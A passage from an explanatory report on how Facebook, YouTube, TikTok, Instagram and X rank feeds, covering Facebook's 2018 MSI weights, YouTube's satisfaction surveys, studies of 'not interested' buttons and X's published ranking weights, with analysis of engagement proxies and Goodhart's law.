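The system without a penalty scores higher on users' current tastes, but its recommendations have no value when judged by the tastes users began with. Adding the penalty lowers the score on current tastes by about 30 per cent and greatly improves the other two scores. These simulations show that such manipulation is possible and that a designer can restrain it, but not how often it happens on real platforms.

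Preference shifts are a problem for nearly every check discussed above. If a system raises v by changing what Dana likes, her visits lengthen, her survey answers improve, and she doesn't want to set a time limit. Her reflective judgment has changed along with her habits, so asking for it no longer helps. One can compare her present tastes with her earlier ones, as Carroll and colleagues do, but her earlier tastes aren't automatically the right standard either. For example, a pop fan may be grateful to a music service that turned her into a jazz lover.

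## Facebook's 2018 change to meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Facebook changed the objective of its News Feed, citing users' well-being. The public knows an unusual amount about this decision because Frances Haugen, a former member of the company's civic integrity team, disclosed more than 1,300 internal documents in 2021.

### The reasons Facebook gave

A month before the change, Facebook researchers Ginsberg and Burke (2017) set out the scientific case for it in *Hard Questions*, which contrasted scrolling passively through posts with talking to friends. In one experiment they cited, students who read Facebook for ten minutes were in a worse mood at the end of the day than students who posted or talked to friends on it. Burke's research with Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University found that people who exchanged more messages, comments and posts reported improvements in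 loneliness and depression. The effects were stronger when they talked with close friends.

This evidence supported a narrower policy than the one Facebook adopted. Ginsberg and Burke noted that broadcasting updates was not enough and that people had to interact one-on-one to benefit. Their review did not suggest that arguing with strangers under a news article would help. They also cited a study in which people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health.

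On 11 January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced a new goal for Facebook's product teams. Until then they had concentrated on showing people relevant posts, and now they were to encourage more contact between friends and relatives. Adam Mosseri, who ran News Feed at the time, explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that the feed would now predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and rank those higher. He warned publishers and businesses that they would lose reach, and said Facebook would keep demoting "engagement-bait", posts that goad people into commenting. The cuts in reach did not apply to paid advertisements, according to Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018).

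Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice and forecast that time spent on Facebook would fall. At the end of January he reported that it had already fallen by about 5 per cent, or 50 million hours a day, in the last quarter of 2017. WBGO's *We're Spending Less Time On Facebook, And Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018) shows that this fall came from earlier changes, including changes to video recommendations, and not from the January announcement. Zuckerberg also wrote that time spent interacting with people was more profitable than time spent watching videos, because people who come across a viral video tend to skip it if they see an ad.

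Facebook also had a less publicised motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Staff feared that users would eventually leave, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article based on the Haugen documents. The two motives are compatible. As an employee said in an internal training video, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them." But the motives lead to the same ranking only if the interactions that bring people back also benefit them.

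### How a comment came to be worth thirty likes

Facebook called its new metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. It ranked posts to maximize MSI and measured its success with the same point system. The weights below are for the first half of 2018, as Metz reported in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* for CNN Business.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
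| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it contained at least five different words or similar units of text. A message or reshare was significant if it met the same test or included a photo or video. Facebook could then multiply the points by a number that depended on how close the two people were: 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and 0.3 if they were strangers. Hagey and Horwitz give a slightly different list, in which some event replies also earned 30 points.

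Staff had little more than a month to choose these numbers. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback was meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the kind of interaction, and many placed a low value on having their posts reshared. Facebook also studied experiments in which some people received extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more original posts each kind of feedback would prompt.

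The weights therefore depended partly on how much each interaction encouraged people to keep posting. That was useful for reversing the decline in posts, but it did not measure how much the feed benefited the person reading it. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society pointed out to Metz that the document describing the surveys did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

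### Why arguments ranked well

The closeness multiplier was a sensible safeguard that could work. Suppose Facebook had ranked the two posts from Dana's feed, the cousin's holiday photo and the reporter's post about a bicycle lane. The table uses Facebook's weights, but the like and comment counts and the multiplier of 1 for a cousin are invented.

| Post | Likes | Significant comments | Closeness | Points |
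|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cousin's photo | 10 | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| Report on the bicycle lane | 4 | 3 | 0.3 | 28.2 |
| The same report, rewritten to attack cyclists | 4 | 8 | 0.3 | 73.2 |

The photo scores higher than the original report, as Facebook intended. But a stranger's comment is still worth 9 points after the discount, and an insult earns as many points as a kind comment of the same length. The reporter can therefore outscore the photo by provoking five more comments from strangers.

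Reshares added to the problem. One component of the ranking, "downstream MSI", raised a post in a user's feed if Facebook predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or reshare it. Dana might see the attack on cyclists because strangers were likely to argue over it, even if she would scroll past it herself. Facebook's researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

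In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the kind of content that was succeeding on the platform. One BuzzFeed list, which made fun of things white people supposedly say, had drawn 16,000 comments and 13,000 shares. Many of the commenters were criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". He had a commercial interest, but an internal Facebook analysis that November supported part of his complaint. It found that posts linking to BuzzFeed drew more clicks when they had more negative comments, as did posts linking to 13 other popular publishers and sites.

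Political parties described similar pressure. In April 2019 Facebook researchers reported an estimate by one Polish party's social media team that its posts had gone from evenly split between positive and negative to 80 per cent negative, explicitly because of the new ranking. Polish parties spoke of a "social civil war" online, according to a Washington Post report in Stars and Stripes (2021). Parties in Spain said they tried not to attack their opponents so harshly but used what worked. Some European parties told Facebook they had changed policy positions to do better on the platform.

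These accounts illustrate Goodhart's law, which Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* summarises as the tendency of a metric to change meaning once people use it as a goal. Before 2018, a long comment may have been decent evidence that a post had started a worthwhile conversation. Once comments determined reach, publishers and political parties had a reason to generate them by any means that worked.

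Outside evidence is consistent with this account but weaker. Nieman Lab (2021) describes a 2019 report that found the change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns, and that the angry reaction dominated many publishers' pages. Later researchers found that by the first half of 2019, shares of posts by local Republican parties in the United States had doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties, although the Democrats posted more often. According to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, they called it "possible" that Facebook's ranking was responsible. The change did not help every provocative publisher. In the first half of 2018, the hard-right site Breitbart lost 46 per cent of its traffic, compared with 13 per cent for BuzzFeed and 12 per cent for ABC News.

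### From five points for anger to none

In 2017, Facebook gave all its reaction emojis five times the weight of a like, reasoning that choosing one took more effort and showed stronger feeling. An employee warned early on that favouring "controversial" posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. Zuckerberg meanwhile encouraged users to press the angry button to show that they disliked something, according to the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). Because an angry reaction counted as much as five likes, users who followed this advice would have seen more posts of the kind they disliked.

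Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to four in 2018. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on political and health misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Staff proposed giving different reactions different weights, but the company dropped a plan to do so worldwide at the last minute. It kept treating all emotions alike, and an employee later wrote that "the voice of caution won out". Other employees argued against different weights, describing anger as a core human emotion and saying that posts that provoke it might be essential to protests against corrupt regimes.

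In 2020, after research found that people consistently disliked receiving angry reactions to their own posts, Facebook reduced the weight of all reactions to 1.5. That September it cut the weight of anger to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to 2. According to a planning document from July, staff had asked the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

Users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not change. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there was no trade-off. Their counts help explain why, since users clicked the angry reaction 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have contributed only about 2 billion points a week, or 3 per cent of the total from likes. Facebook could give up such a small signal without losing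 activity, but this is little evidence of what would happen if it reduced the weight on comments and reshares.

### Corrections that could not cost engagement

Facebook's data scientists also tested removing downstream MSI. Reducing it for posts about civic matters and health lowered the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending the change to other subjects. According to Stepanov's memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

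That condition was hard to meet. Ranking posts by how many comments and reshares they are likely to get tends to increase both, so dropping the component will usually reduce MSI. Facebook was judging a correction to its metric by that same metric, so the guardrail protected engagement.

Facebook had good reason to extend the change to all posts, because in many countries at risk of violence its software was poor at recognising which posts were civic. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, one of the leaked documents, describes a plan to remove downstream MSI from all posts in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States. The experiment would last a month and compare this change and two other limits on reshares with a control group. It was meant to measure the effects on inflammatory content and misinformation, but also on "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions". A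 session is counted each time somebody opens Facebook.

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), a New York Times article, describes another experiment whose outcome depended on sessions. Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that posts with a large audience were more likely to be rated bad. A team trained a model to predict these ratings and demoted posts with a predicted rating of bad. Objectionable content became less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. The team called the outcome good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions", so it tried a second version that demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This version left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

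The fall in sessions could mean that people valued the new feed less, since in Kleinberg and colleagues' model the reflective self decides whether to open the app. A post can be bad for the world and still entertain its reader. But people also open apps out of habit, as Allcott and colleagues found, so the fall does not necessarily show that users were better off before. To find out, Facebook would have needed to ask users which version they preferred after some weeks with each. It counted the fall against the new feed without settling this, and so put a measure of retention ahead of what users had said about the posts.

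Although MSI was its stated objective, Facebook was also willing to move away from it when that helped retention. By April 2018 the company had found that relying on the metric was "hurting" daily use on Android phones in India, and by September it was showing more video in 11 countries. Early in 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI "was no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions" and that ranking public content was a better strategy.

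### Facebook's reply and the limits of the documents

Facebook's spokesperson Andy Stone said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, because some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. This is true, but the internal researchers had claimed only that the ranking rewarded divisive posts. The company also said that MSI was not a "sea change", since it had ranked by likes, comments and shares before, and that it had tested several versions before launch. Another spokesperson told Roose and colleagues, about the 2020 experiments, that Facebook never made a change to News Feed "solely" because of its effect on time spent. That leaves open how much weight Facebook gives such effects. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage.

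Haugen, who opposed the company's conduct, chose the documents, and many came from employees whose job was to look for harm. The record is incomplete even on the subjects it covers. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin call the documents "unfiltered, if fragmented" in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. The technology site Gizmodo, which published them, withheld two parts of a series explaining MSI because they contained sensitive information. Employees often disagreed in the comments, and a memo can show that somebody held a view without showing that the company shared it or what executives said when they met.

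They also contain evidence in Facebook's favour. In a 2018 presentation, "Is Ranking Good?", an employee described the evidence for ranking as "extensive, and nearly universal" and wrote that usage dropped immediately wherever Facebook switched it off. But the employee also argued that ranking had weakened friendship on the site by letting people add friends they did not care about with almost no downside. According to a memo that Hagey and Horwitz cite, users found content from close connections more trustworthy and more meaningful after the 2018 change. Yet in repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined.

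It is unclear how the change affected the time people spent on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz report that in August 2018 tests, time on the platform fell as predicted, while daily use mostly improved. According to a 2019 note cited by Metz, MSI increased the time people spent looking at their News Feeds. These may be different measures, since time on Facebook includes activities outside the feed, but the quoted documents are not enough to confirm this.

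The internal tests are the most reliable evidence on cause and effect, because Facebook changed part of the ranking and measured the result. The link between angry reactions and misinformation is only a correlation, and Facebook changed several other weights when it cut the weight on angry reactions to zero. Political parties' accounts of their own behaviour are weaker still, because a party that campaigns negatively has an incentive to blame an algorithm. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43 per cent in the 15 months after the Catalan clashes of autumn 2017, but the clashes could explain much of the increase.

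### What Meta says it ranks for now

Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, has come to describe surveys as a larger part of how it ranks posts. Facebook's *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019) announced that the company would use survey answers to predict which links people would find worth their time. By January 2021, its engineers wrote that surveys also guided how much weight each predicted action received, for example when a user was more likely to "like" one post but to share another (Facebook, 2021). In June 2023, the company released 22 "system cards", which are short public descriptions of how its ranking systems work (Meta, *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram*, 2023).

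Meta says the main feed now has over 100 prediction models, whose overall goal is to make Facebook valuable to people over the long term, not only while they are looking at a given post. This goal is close to the reflective standard for a user's interests. Meta groups the predictions by how well they indicate value and says it tends to use the top group most. That group includes predictions of clicks, shares, viewing time, "meaningful" interaction, and whether a person would want to see more or less from an author. It also includes the number of further comments a post will attract if the user comments on or shares it, which resembles downstream MSI. The prediction of whether the user will find the post worth their time is in the second group.

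Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a system card updated on 24 June 2026, states that the feed orders posts by what a person will find "most valuable and relevant". It also says that the models help select "content you're most likely to engage with". Of these two descriptions of the same system, a computer can check only the second. The card publishes no weights, so readers cannot repeat for the current feed the calculation that the Haugen documents made possible for 2018.

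Friends are also less central to Meta's stated goal than they were in 2018. The company now says it wants people to see valuable posts whether or not they come from people they know, and Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* describes a separate system for adding posts from pages and groups that a user may not follow. Users can hide posts, ask for more or less of something, or open a tab that shows the newest posts first, but few are likely to do so. At a workshop held by the Partnership on AI in 2020, companies said that only one or two per cent of their users ever adjusted a control.

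Meta's most direct attempt to ask people what they want is a model for Facebook Reels, its short-video feature, that it described in January 2026. Meta asks randomly chosen users "How well does this video match your interests?" on a five-point scale and trains the model on their answers. PPC Land (2026) reports that Meta adopted this method because watch time and likes had failed to capture what people wanted to see. A predicted answer is probably a better proxy for a user's interests than a predicted comment, but it is still a proxy, because a video can match someone's interests and still keep them up when they would be better off asleep. Meta reported both better matches between videos and viewers and better retention, so with this model it has not yet faced the choice that the "bad for the world" team faced in 2020.

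## YouTube's move from watch time to user satisfaction

YouTube's help pages now list two goals for its algorithm: to help viewers find videos they want to watch, and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". YouTube adopted the second goal after ranking videos first by clicks and then by viewing time.

YouTube told this history in *On YouTube's recommendation system*, a 2021 post by Cristos Goodrow, who had worked on the system for more than a decade. In 2008 the site recommended whatever was popular, and few people watched those videos. Personalised recommendations relied on clicks at first, but by 2011 the company had learned that a click was weak evidence that a viewer wanted to watch a video. A tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights might click on several promising thumbnails and find only people in their bedrooms talking about the match. In 2012 YouTube added watch time to the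 ranking, and views immediately fell by 20 per cent.

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) described the system that followed. It ranked videos by expected watch time per showing because, according to the paper, ranking by clicks often promoted deceptive videos that people did not finish. The engineers knew that watch time was a stand-in for satisfaction. Viewers rarely told YouTube whether a video had satisfied them, so the team had to infer it from noisy records of behaviour.

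Goodrow admitted in the post that watch time can mislead too. "Sometimes I've stayed up late, watching random videos," Goodrow wrote, adding that learning a language on YouTube would have been a better use of the time. YouTube therefore began to measure "valued watchtime", which counts only the time people spend on videos they rate four or five stars out of five.

### How a few ratings become a score for every video

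Most viewings never receive a rating, so YouTube, like Meta, trains a model to predict the missing ones. The model learns which facts about a video, a viewer and the viewer's behaviour tend to go with high ratings. YouTube can use it to estimate what rating Dana would give a video she has not seen, even if she has never answered a survey. To test the model, YouTube compares its predictions with survey answers kept out of the training data.

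The ranking formula combines the estimate with predictions of clicks and viewing time. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) presented a YouTube system with several competing objectives. The paper argues that no single behaviour reflects a video's true value to the user, so the system estimates several behaviours and kinds of value and combines the estimates into one score.

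Take Dana's search for help with a dripping tap. The table compares a short, clear tutorial with a padded series, using invented numbers.

| | Short tutorial | Padded series |
|---|---|---|
| Expected viewing time in minutes | 4 | 9 |
| Chance that Dana would give four or five stars | 80% | 40% |
| Score from viewing time alone | 4 | 9 |
| Score with 20 points × chance of a high rating added | 20 | 17 |
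| Expected valued watch time in minutes | 3.2 | 3.6 |

Adding the predicted rating moves the tutorial to the top if the rating's weight is more than 12.5. YouTube does not publish its weights, and Goodrow wrote that the importance of each signal varies from person to person. The last row shows a weakness of valued watch time as a measure of success, which is that it still rewards length. The padded series wins even though Dana is only half as likely to be pleased with it.

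### What a star rating captures

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) is the best public account of how such surveys perform. It summarizes the conclusions of a day-long workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms, three universities and a research institute. Five of the seven platforms were already using surveys about individual items.

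One advantage of these surveys over clicks and comments is that a company can show them to a random sample of users, whereas a small minority produces most of the engagement on many platforms. But people still choose whether to answer. If those who ignore surveys have different tastes from those who respond, the model will misjudge them. YouTube's check against held-back answers will not reveal the error, because those answers also come from people who respond.

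The predictions are also a weak guide to whether any one person will like a particular video. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, where 1 would be perfect and 0 would be no better than chance. That accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation in answers. If the ratings followed a bell curve, showing people the tenth of videos with the highest predictions would still raise the average rating by about a third of a standard deviation, which is a useful gain across billions of viewings.

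The wording of the survey also matters. Participants found that people rarely choose anything below four on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is a low bar. If nearly every video gets four stars, nearly all watch time counts as valued. YouTube has tried to spread out the answers by using a scale that runs from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding" and has only one negative option.

Because the model predicts ratings partly from behaviour, a video that people find hard to stop watching may still get a high predicted rating. But the model should give each behaviour only as much weight as the survey answers justify. Goodrow gives the example of a viewer who shares everything, even videos they rate one or two stars. The system learns to discount that viewer's shares. It can do this only where it has enough survey answers, and several platforms told the workshop that the same model's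 accuracy varied between subjects, such as cats and politics, and between users.

Even perfectly predicted star ratings would miss Goodrow's regret about the late night, because the survey covers one video at a time. Cunningham and colleagues suggest surveying users about a whole session as a useful middle ground between asking about single items and asking about a person's life.

YouTube also overrides user satisfaction on some subjects. Goodrow wrote that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but that the company does not want to recommend it. Human evaluators rate the reliability of news and information videos, and a model extends their judgements to the rest of the site. After YouTube began demoting "borderline" videos in 2019, Americans spent 70 per cent less time watching borderline videos that it recommended from channels they did not subscribe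 to.

### Short tests and long ones

Companies also judge a ranking by retention, which Cunningham and colleagues define as a measure of people's active choice to use a platform, such as the number who open it each day. Ranking by predicted engagement improves retention. Several platforms kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years, and those users spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to keep coming back. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of ranking by engagement, since the ordinary feeds also used other signals.

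The ranking that draws the most engagement this month can lose users later. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a group without the change. Goodrow's post omits the initial drop and reports a gain of 0.5 per cent over two and a half months. Facebook ran the reverse experiment by removing some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month they were seeing about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. Platforms typically decide whether to launch a change after one or two weeks, when both companies would probably have chosen the ranking that did worse in the end.

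Quality measures are the best-documented way to improve on engagement, and there is less evidence for surveys. Multiple platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but not every survey did, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence. Meta has since provided some, reporting in January 2026 that a survey-trained model improved retention on Reels, though this is a company's own announcement about a single product.

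Many of the workshop's conclusions rest on private results from people who build these systems, and Cunningham and colleagues openly favour wider use of surveys and quality measures. They also acknowledge that most ranking changes have too small an effect on people's overall satisfaction with a platform for an experiment to detect. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its switch to ranking for meaningful social interactions and found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months.

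This makes YouTube's second goal hard to check, even inside the company. Long-term satisfaction barely changes in experiments, while return visits are easy to count. According to Social Media Today, YouTube product manager Rachel Alves has described the key aim of the recommendations as keeping users coming back. But people also return out of habit, so keeping them coming back is not the same as satisfying them.

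### Buttons for saying no

Viewers can also object to a recommendation. *Does This Button Work?*, a study by Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, tested how much this helps. It ran from December 2021 to June 2022 with 22,722 volunteers, according to Screen Rant.

The volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. Mozilla randomly assigned each volunteer to a group, which determined whether pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or none. For *Meager and inadequate*, Mozilla's researchers paired each rejected video with the videos YouTube recommended afterwards. Research assistants judged whether the videos in about 40,000 of these pairs were too similar, and a model trained on their judgements assessed the rest.

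Liu, Wu and Resnick tested the same controls with automated accounts in August 2022 (*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, 2023). Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as antitheism or right-wing politics, and then spent 40 rounds using a single method to try to get rid of that topic.

| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
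|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 30–45% |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

"Not interested" was the most effective control in the study that used automated accounts and the least effective in Mozilla's study of volunteers. The results probably differ because the automated accounts pressed the button repeatedly on a single topic and watched nothing new, while Mozilla's volunteers rejected whatever annoyed them and went on using YouTube as usual. The button seems to work for users who are as persistent as the automated accounts. Even for those accounts, it had no significant effect on the recommendations beside a playing video, and Mozilla also found the controls weaker there than on the homepage.

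Mozilla's percentages are also hard to interpret without a baseline. Among volunteers whose button sent no feedback, about 2.3 per cent of later recommendations resembled a rejected video, so preventing 43 per cent of those recommendations would leave roughly 1.3 per cent.

YouTube rejected the study. Its spokeswoman Elena Hernandez said that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers, according to Washington Examiner's *YouTube 'dislike' button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*. TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want* reports that the company also said the controls act on a particular video or channel. This is a fair objection to part of Mozilla's method, since one of its examples of a bad recommendation pairs two Fox News clips on different subjects, and a viewer might reject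 the first and want the second. But the objection does not apply to volunteers who pressed "Don't recommend channel" and still saw that channel, at about a quarter of the usual rate. Some of them may have watched the channel again after pressing the button, though Mozilla thought this unlikely to explain every case.

In a survey by Liu and colleagues, 44 per cent of respondents did not know that the "Not interested" button existed. Mozilla's volunteers gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos when they had its one-click button and 37 times when they had only YouTube's own menus, although the difference was statistically significant only when Mozilla left out the heaviest users of the controls. YouTube could probably collect far more negative feedback if it made its controls easier to find and use.

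Even rare negative feedback can improve a feed for everyone. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions about 0.5 per cent as often as positive ones. It trained a model to predict dislikes, partly from clicks on the small X in the corner of a post. When it used the predictions in ranking, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3 per cent and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10 per cent. However, Cunningham and colleagues note that groups can strategically report or block posts so that fewer people see them.

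### When the old interest comes back

The YouTube experiments are now four years old, and such results go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier tests of TikTok after three years and found significant changes. Watching now influenced the feed most, especially watching a video for longer or more than once.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, report a more recent test, also on TikTok, of how objecting to videos affects recommendations. They built up an account's interest in a topic and copied its viewing history to new accounts, so that each copy began with the same personalised feed. In a trial with cooking videos, the videos made up 30.5 per cent of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16 per cent for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75 per cent for accounts that marked them "Not interested", which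 was close to the level in an account with no history.

The researchers then had some of the accounts start watching the topic again. Among accounts that had only skipped the videos, the topic returned in 11 of 15 runs covering cooking, fitness and sports betting. Among those that had used "Not interested", it returned in 5 of 15. The button's effect lasted better than that of skipping, but renewed watching could still override it.

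Whether that is a fault depends on why the person watched. Someone who has taken up cooking again wants the recipes back, but someone trying to stop gambling who gives in to one betting video may need TikTok to keep following the earlier instruction. TikTok observes the same behaviour in both cases, and a system that lets recent viewing outweigh an explicit request will fail the second person. Betting videos returned less often than the other two topics, but five runs per topic are too few to show that TikTok takes special care with gambling.

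### Asking for a feed in words

Cunningham and colleagues thought generative AI might let people describe what they want in ordinary language, but doubted that many would write whole sentences when so few used simpler controls. Platforms have since built such tools and tried to reduce the typing they require.

Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced the December launch of "Your Algorithm" for Reels videos in the United States. Users see an AI-written summary of the topics Instagram associates with them, and can ask for more or less of each or add others. By June 2026 the tool also covered the main feed and the Explore page, and was available worldwide in English. Some recommended posts carry a label, such as "From Running", that lets users see which interest a post is based on and change that interest. Search Engine Land notes that TikTok's earlier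 Manage Topics tool offers only broad categories such as travel.

In November 2025, YouTube began a small trial of separate, custom feeds, according to heise online's *YouTube*. A viewer types a request or picks a suggested one, and a language model finds videos to match. One suggestion was "AI policy breakdowns under 15 mins" (Yildirim, *YouTube Will Now Let You Customize Your Algorithm Using AI*, 2026). By October 2026, viewers could save three such feeds, or eight with YouTube Premium (Sharma, *YouTube's latest trick lets you build a custom feed*, 2026). In November, YouTube moved the feeds to the top navigation bar, still only for users in the United States (Hutchinson, *YouTube expands custom feeds and offers new partnership options*, 2026).

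These requests affect recommendations less than viewing behaviour does. According to YouTube's help page, a request applies within its own feed and expires after 30 days without use, while videos watched there join the ordinary watch history and may influence the main homepage. The tool also requires an active watch history and takes past viewing into account, so someone who wants to escape old habits cannot use it to start afresh. Instagram's tool goes further because it changes the main feed.

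Neither company's announcement gives figures on how closely the feeds follow what people ask for. *YouTube lifts custom feed limit to 3, or 8 for Premium members* (Rijo, 2026) notes that YouTube is monitoring the effect on views, watch time and revenue, but those metrics don't measure whether viewers got what they requested. Stray and colleagues point out that feeling in control is different from having control, so asking users whether they feel in control would not be enough either.

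Researchers could directly test the effect of a user's request with copied accounts like those of Kaplan and colleagues. They could give two Instagram accounts the same history, request less sports betting on one, and then use both identically. The difference between the feeds would show the effect of the request. If the researchers then watched a few betting videos to the end on both accounts, they could also see how long the effect lasted.

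## Audits of the Twitter and X ranking algorithm

Twitter published the weights in its ranking formula in spring 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, no major social media platform had done so before. Facebook and YouTube do not publish their weights.

The ranking formula combined ten predicted behaviours. With a retweet counted as 1, a reply counted as 27 and a reply that the author answered counted as 75, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Reporting a tweet counted as about −369, according to helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*.

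Take the reporter's post about the bicycle lane again, with invented predictions. Of 100,000 people like Dana, 100 would retweet it, 300 would reply, 100 of those would get an answer from the reporter, and one would report the post. An answered reply earns both weights, because the formula adds up every prediction. For these four actions the score per 100,000 showings is:

(100 × 1) + (300 × 27) + (100 × 75) − (1 × 369) = 15,331

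Nearly all of this comes from replies. If the model predicted no chance of the reporter answering anyone, the post would lose almost half its score. The formula therefore gave authors a strong reason to talk or argue with their readers.

The published code did not include the ranking weights. Twitter adjusted them so often that it stored them elsewhere and had to publish them separately. It also withheld the trained models and their training data to protect users' privacy, so nobody outside the company could calculate what a particular user would see.

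### The code X released in 2026

Before X published the code for its Grok-based system in January 2026, Musk promised monthly updates, according to PPC Land. Major updates followed in May and August. John Thickstun, a Cornell computer scientist, told Engadget that the January code was a "redacted" version of the algorithm. X had left out the weights "for security reasons" and had also omitted the training data and the trained model. In May, X added a small demonstration model that outsiders could run.

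The weights were published on 13 August. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists fifteen of them. A like counts 0.5, a repost 1, a reply or quotation 5, and copying the link to a post 20. Tapping "not interested" counts −43.2, muting the author −58.8, blocking the author −31.2, and reporting the post −234. A reply now counts five times as much as a repost, down from 27 times in 2023.

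The weights apply to predicted probabilities, and a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If it were exactly a thousand times less likely, predicted reports would take away a little under half of what predicted likes add. Some readers divided the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a note to the code the next day to correct them.

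The table applies five of the weights to the bicycle-lane post and the holiday photo from Dana's cousin. The predicted numbers of actions per 100,000 showings are again invented.

| Predicted action | Weight | Cousin's photo | Bicycle-lane post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Reply | 5 | 100 | 300 |
| Copy link | 20 | 5 | 40 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 10 | 20 |
| Report | −234 | 0 | 1 |
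| **Score** | | **668** | **1,402** |

X multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow its author, which lowers the bicycle-lane post to about 1,052, but it still ranks first. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walk-through of the code, describes another rule that raises the weight on a reply from 5 to 20 for original posts when the viewer and the author follow each other. If Dana and her cousin follow each other, the photo scores 2,168 and ranks first instead. Like Facebook's closeness multiplier of 2018, this rule favours friends, but only those whose posts Dana is likely to reply to.

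The table leaves out most of the formula, which uses about sixty predictions. One of those left out is how many seconds Dana will spend looking at a post. Each second has a weight of only 0.004, but viewing time can still add a lot to a score because nearly everyone who sees a post looks at it for a moment, while few people reply. If the model predicts plain seconds, five seconds of viewing would add 2,000 points to each total in the table, more than either post earns from everything else. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that the model may rescale its predictions, so the real contribution could be quite different. The Knight First Amendment Institute had been pleased that the 2023 formula apparently ignored pauses while scrolling, because people slow down for trashy posts they would never share.

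### What published code can prove

Code is good evidence of a company's explicit rules. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026), a blog post by Clayton Bax, describes several rules in X's code that the company did not mention in its announcement. X's system for detecting coordinated spam in replies skips any thread started by someone with fewer than 1,000 followers. It also exempts accounts with a grey badge, which X gives to governments and multilateral organisations. These are policy decisions, and a user whose threads are skipped can now point to the line of code that excludes them.

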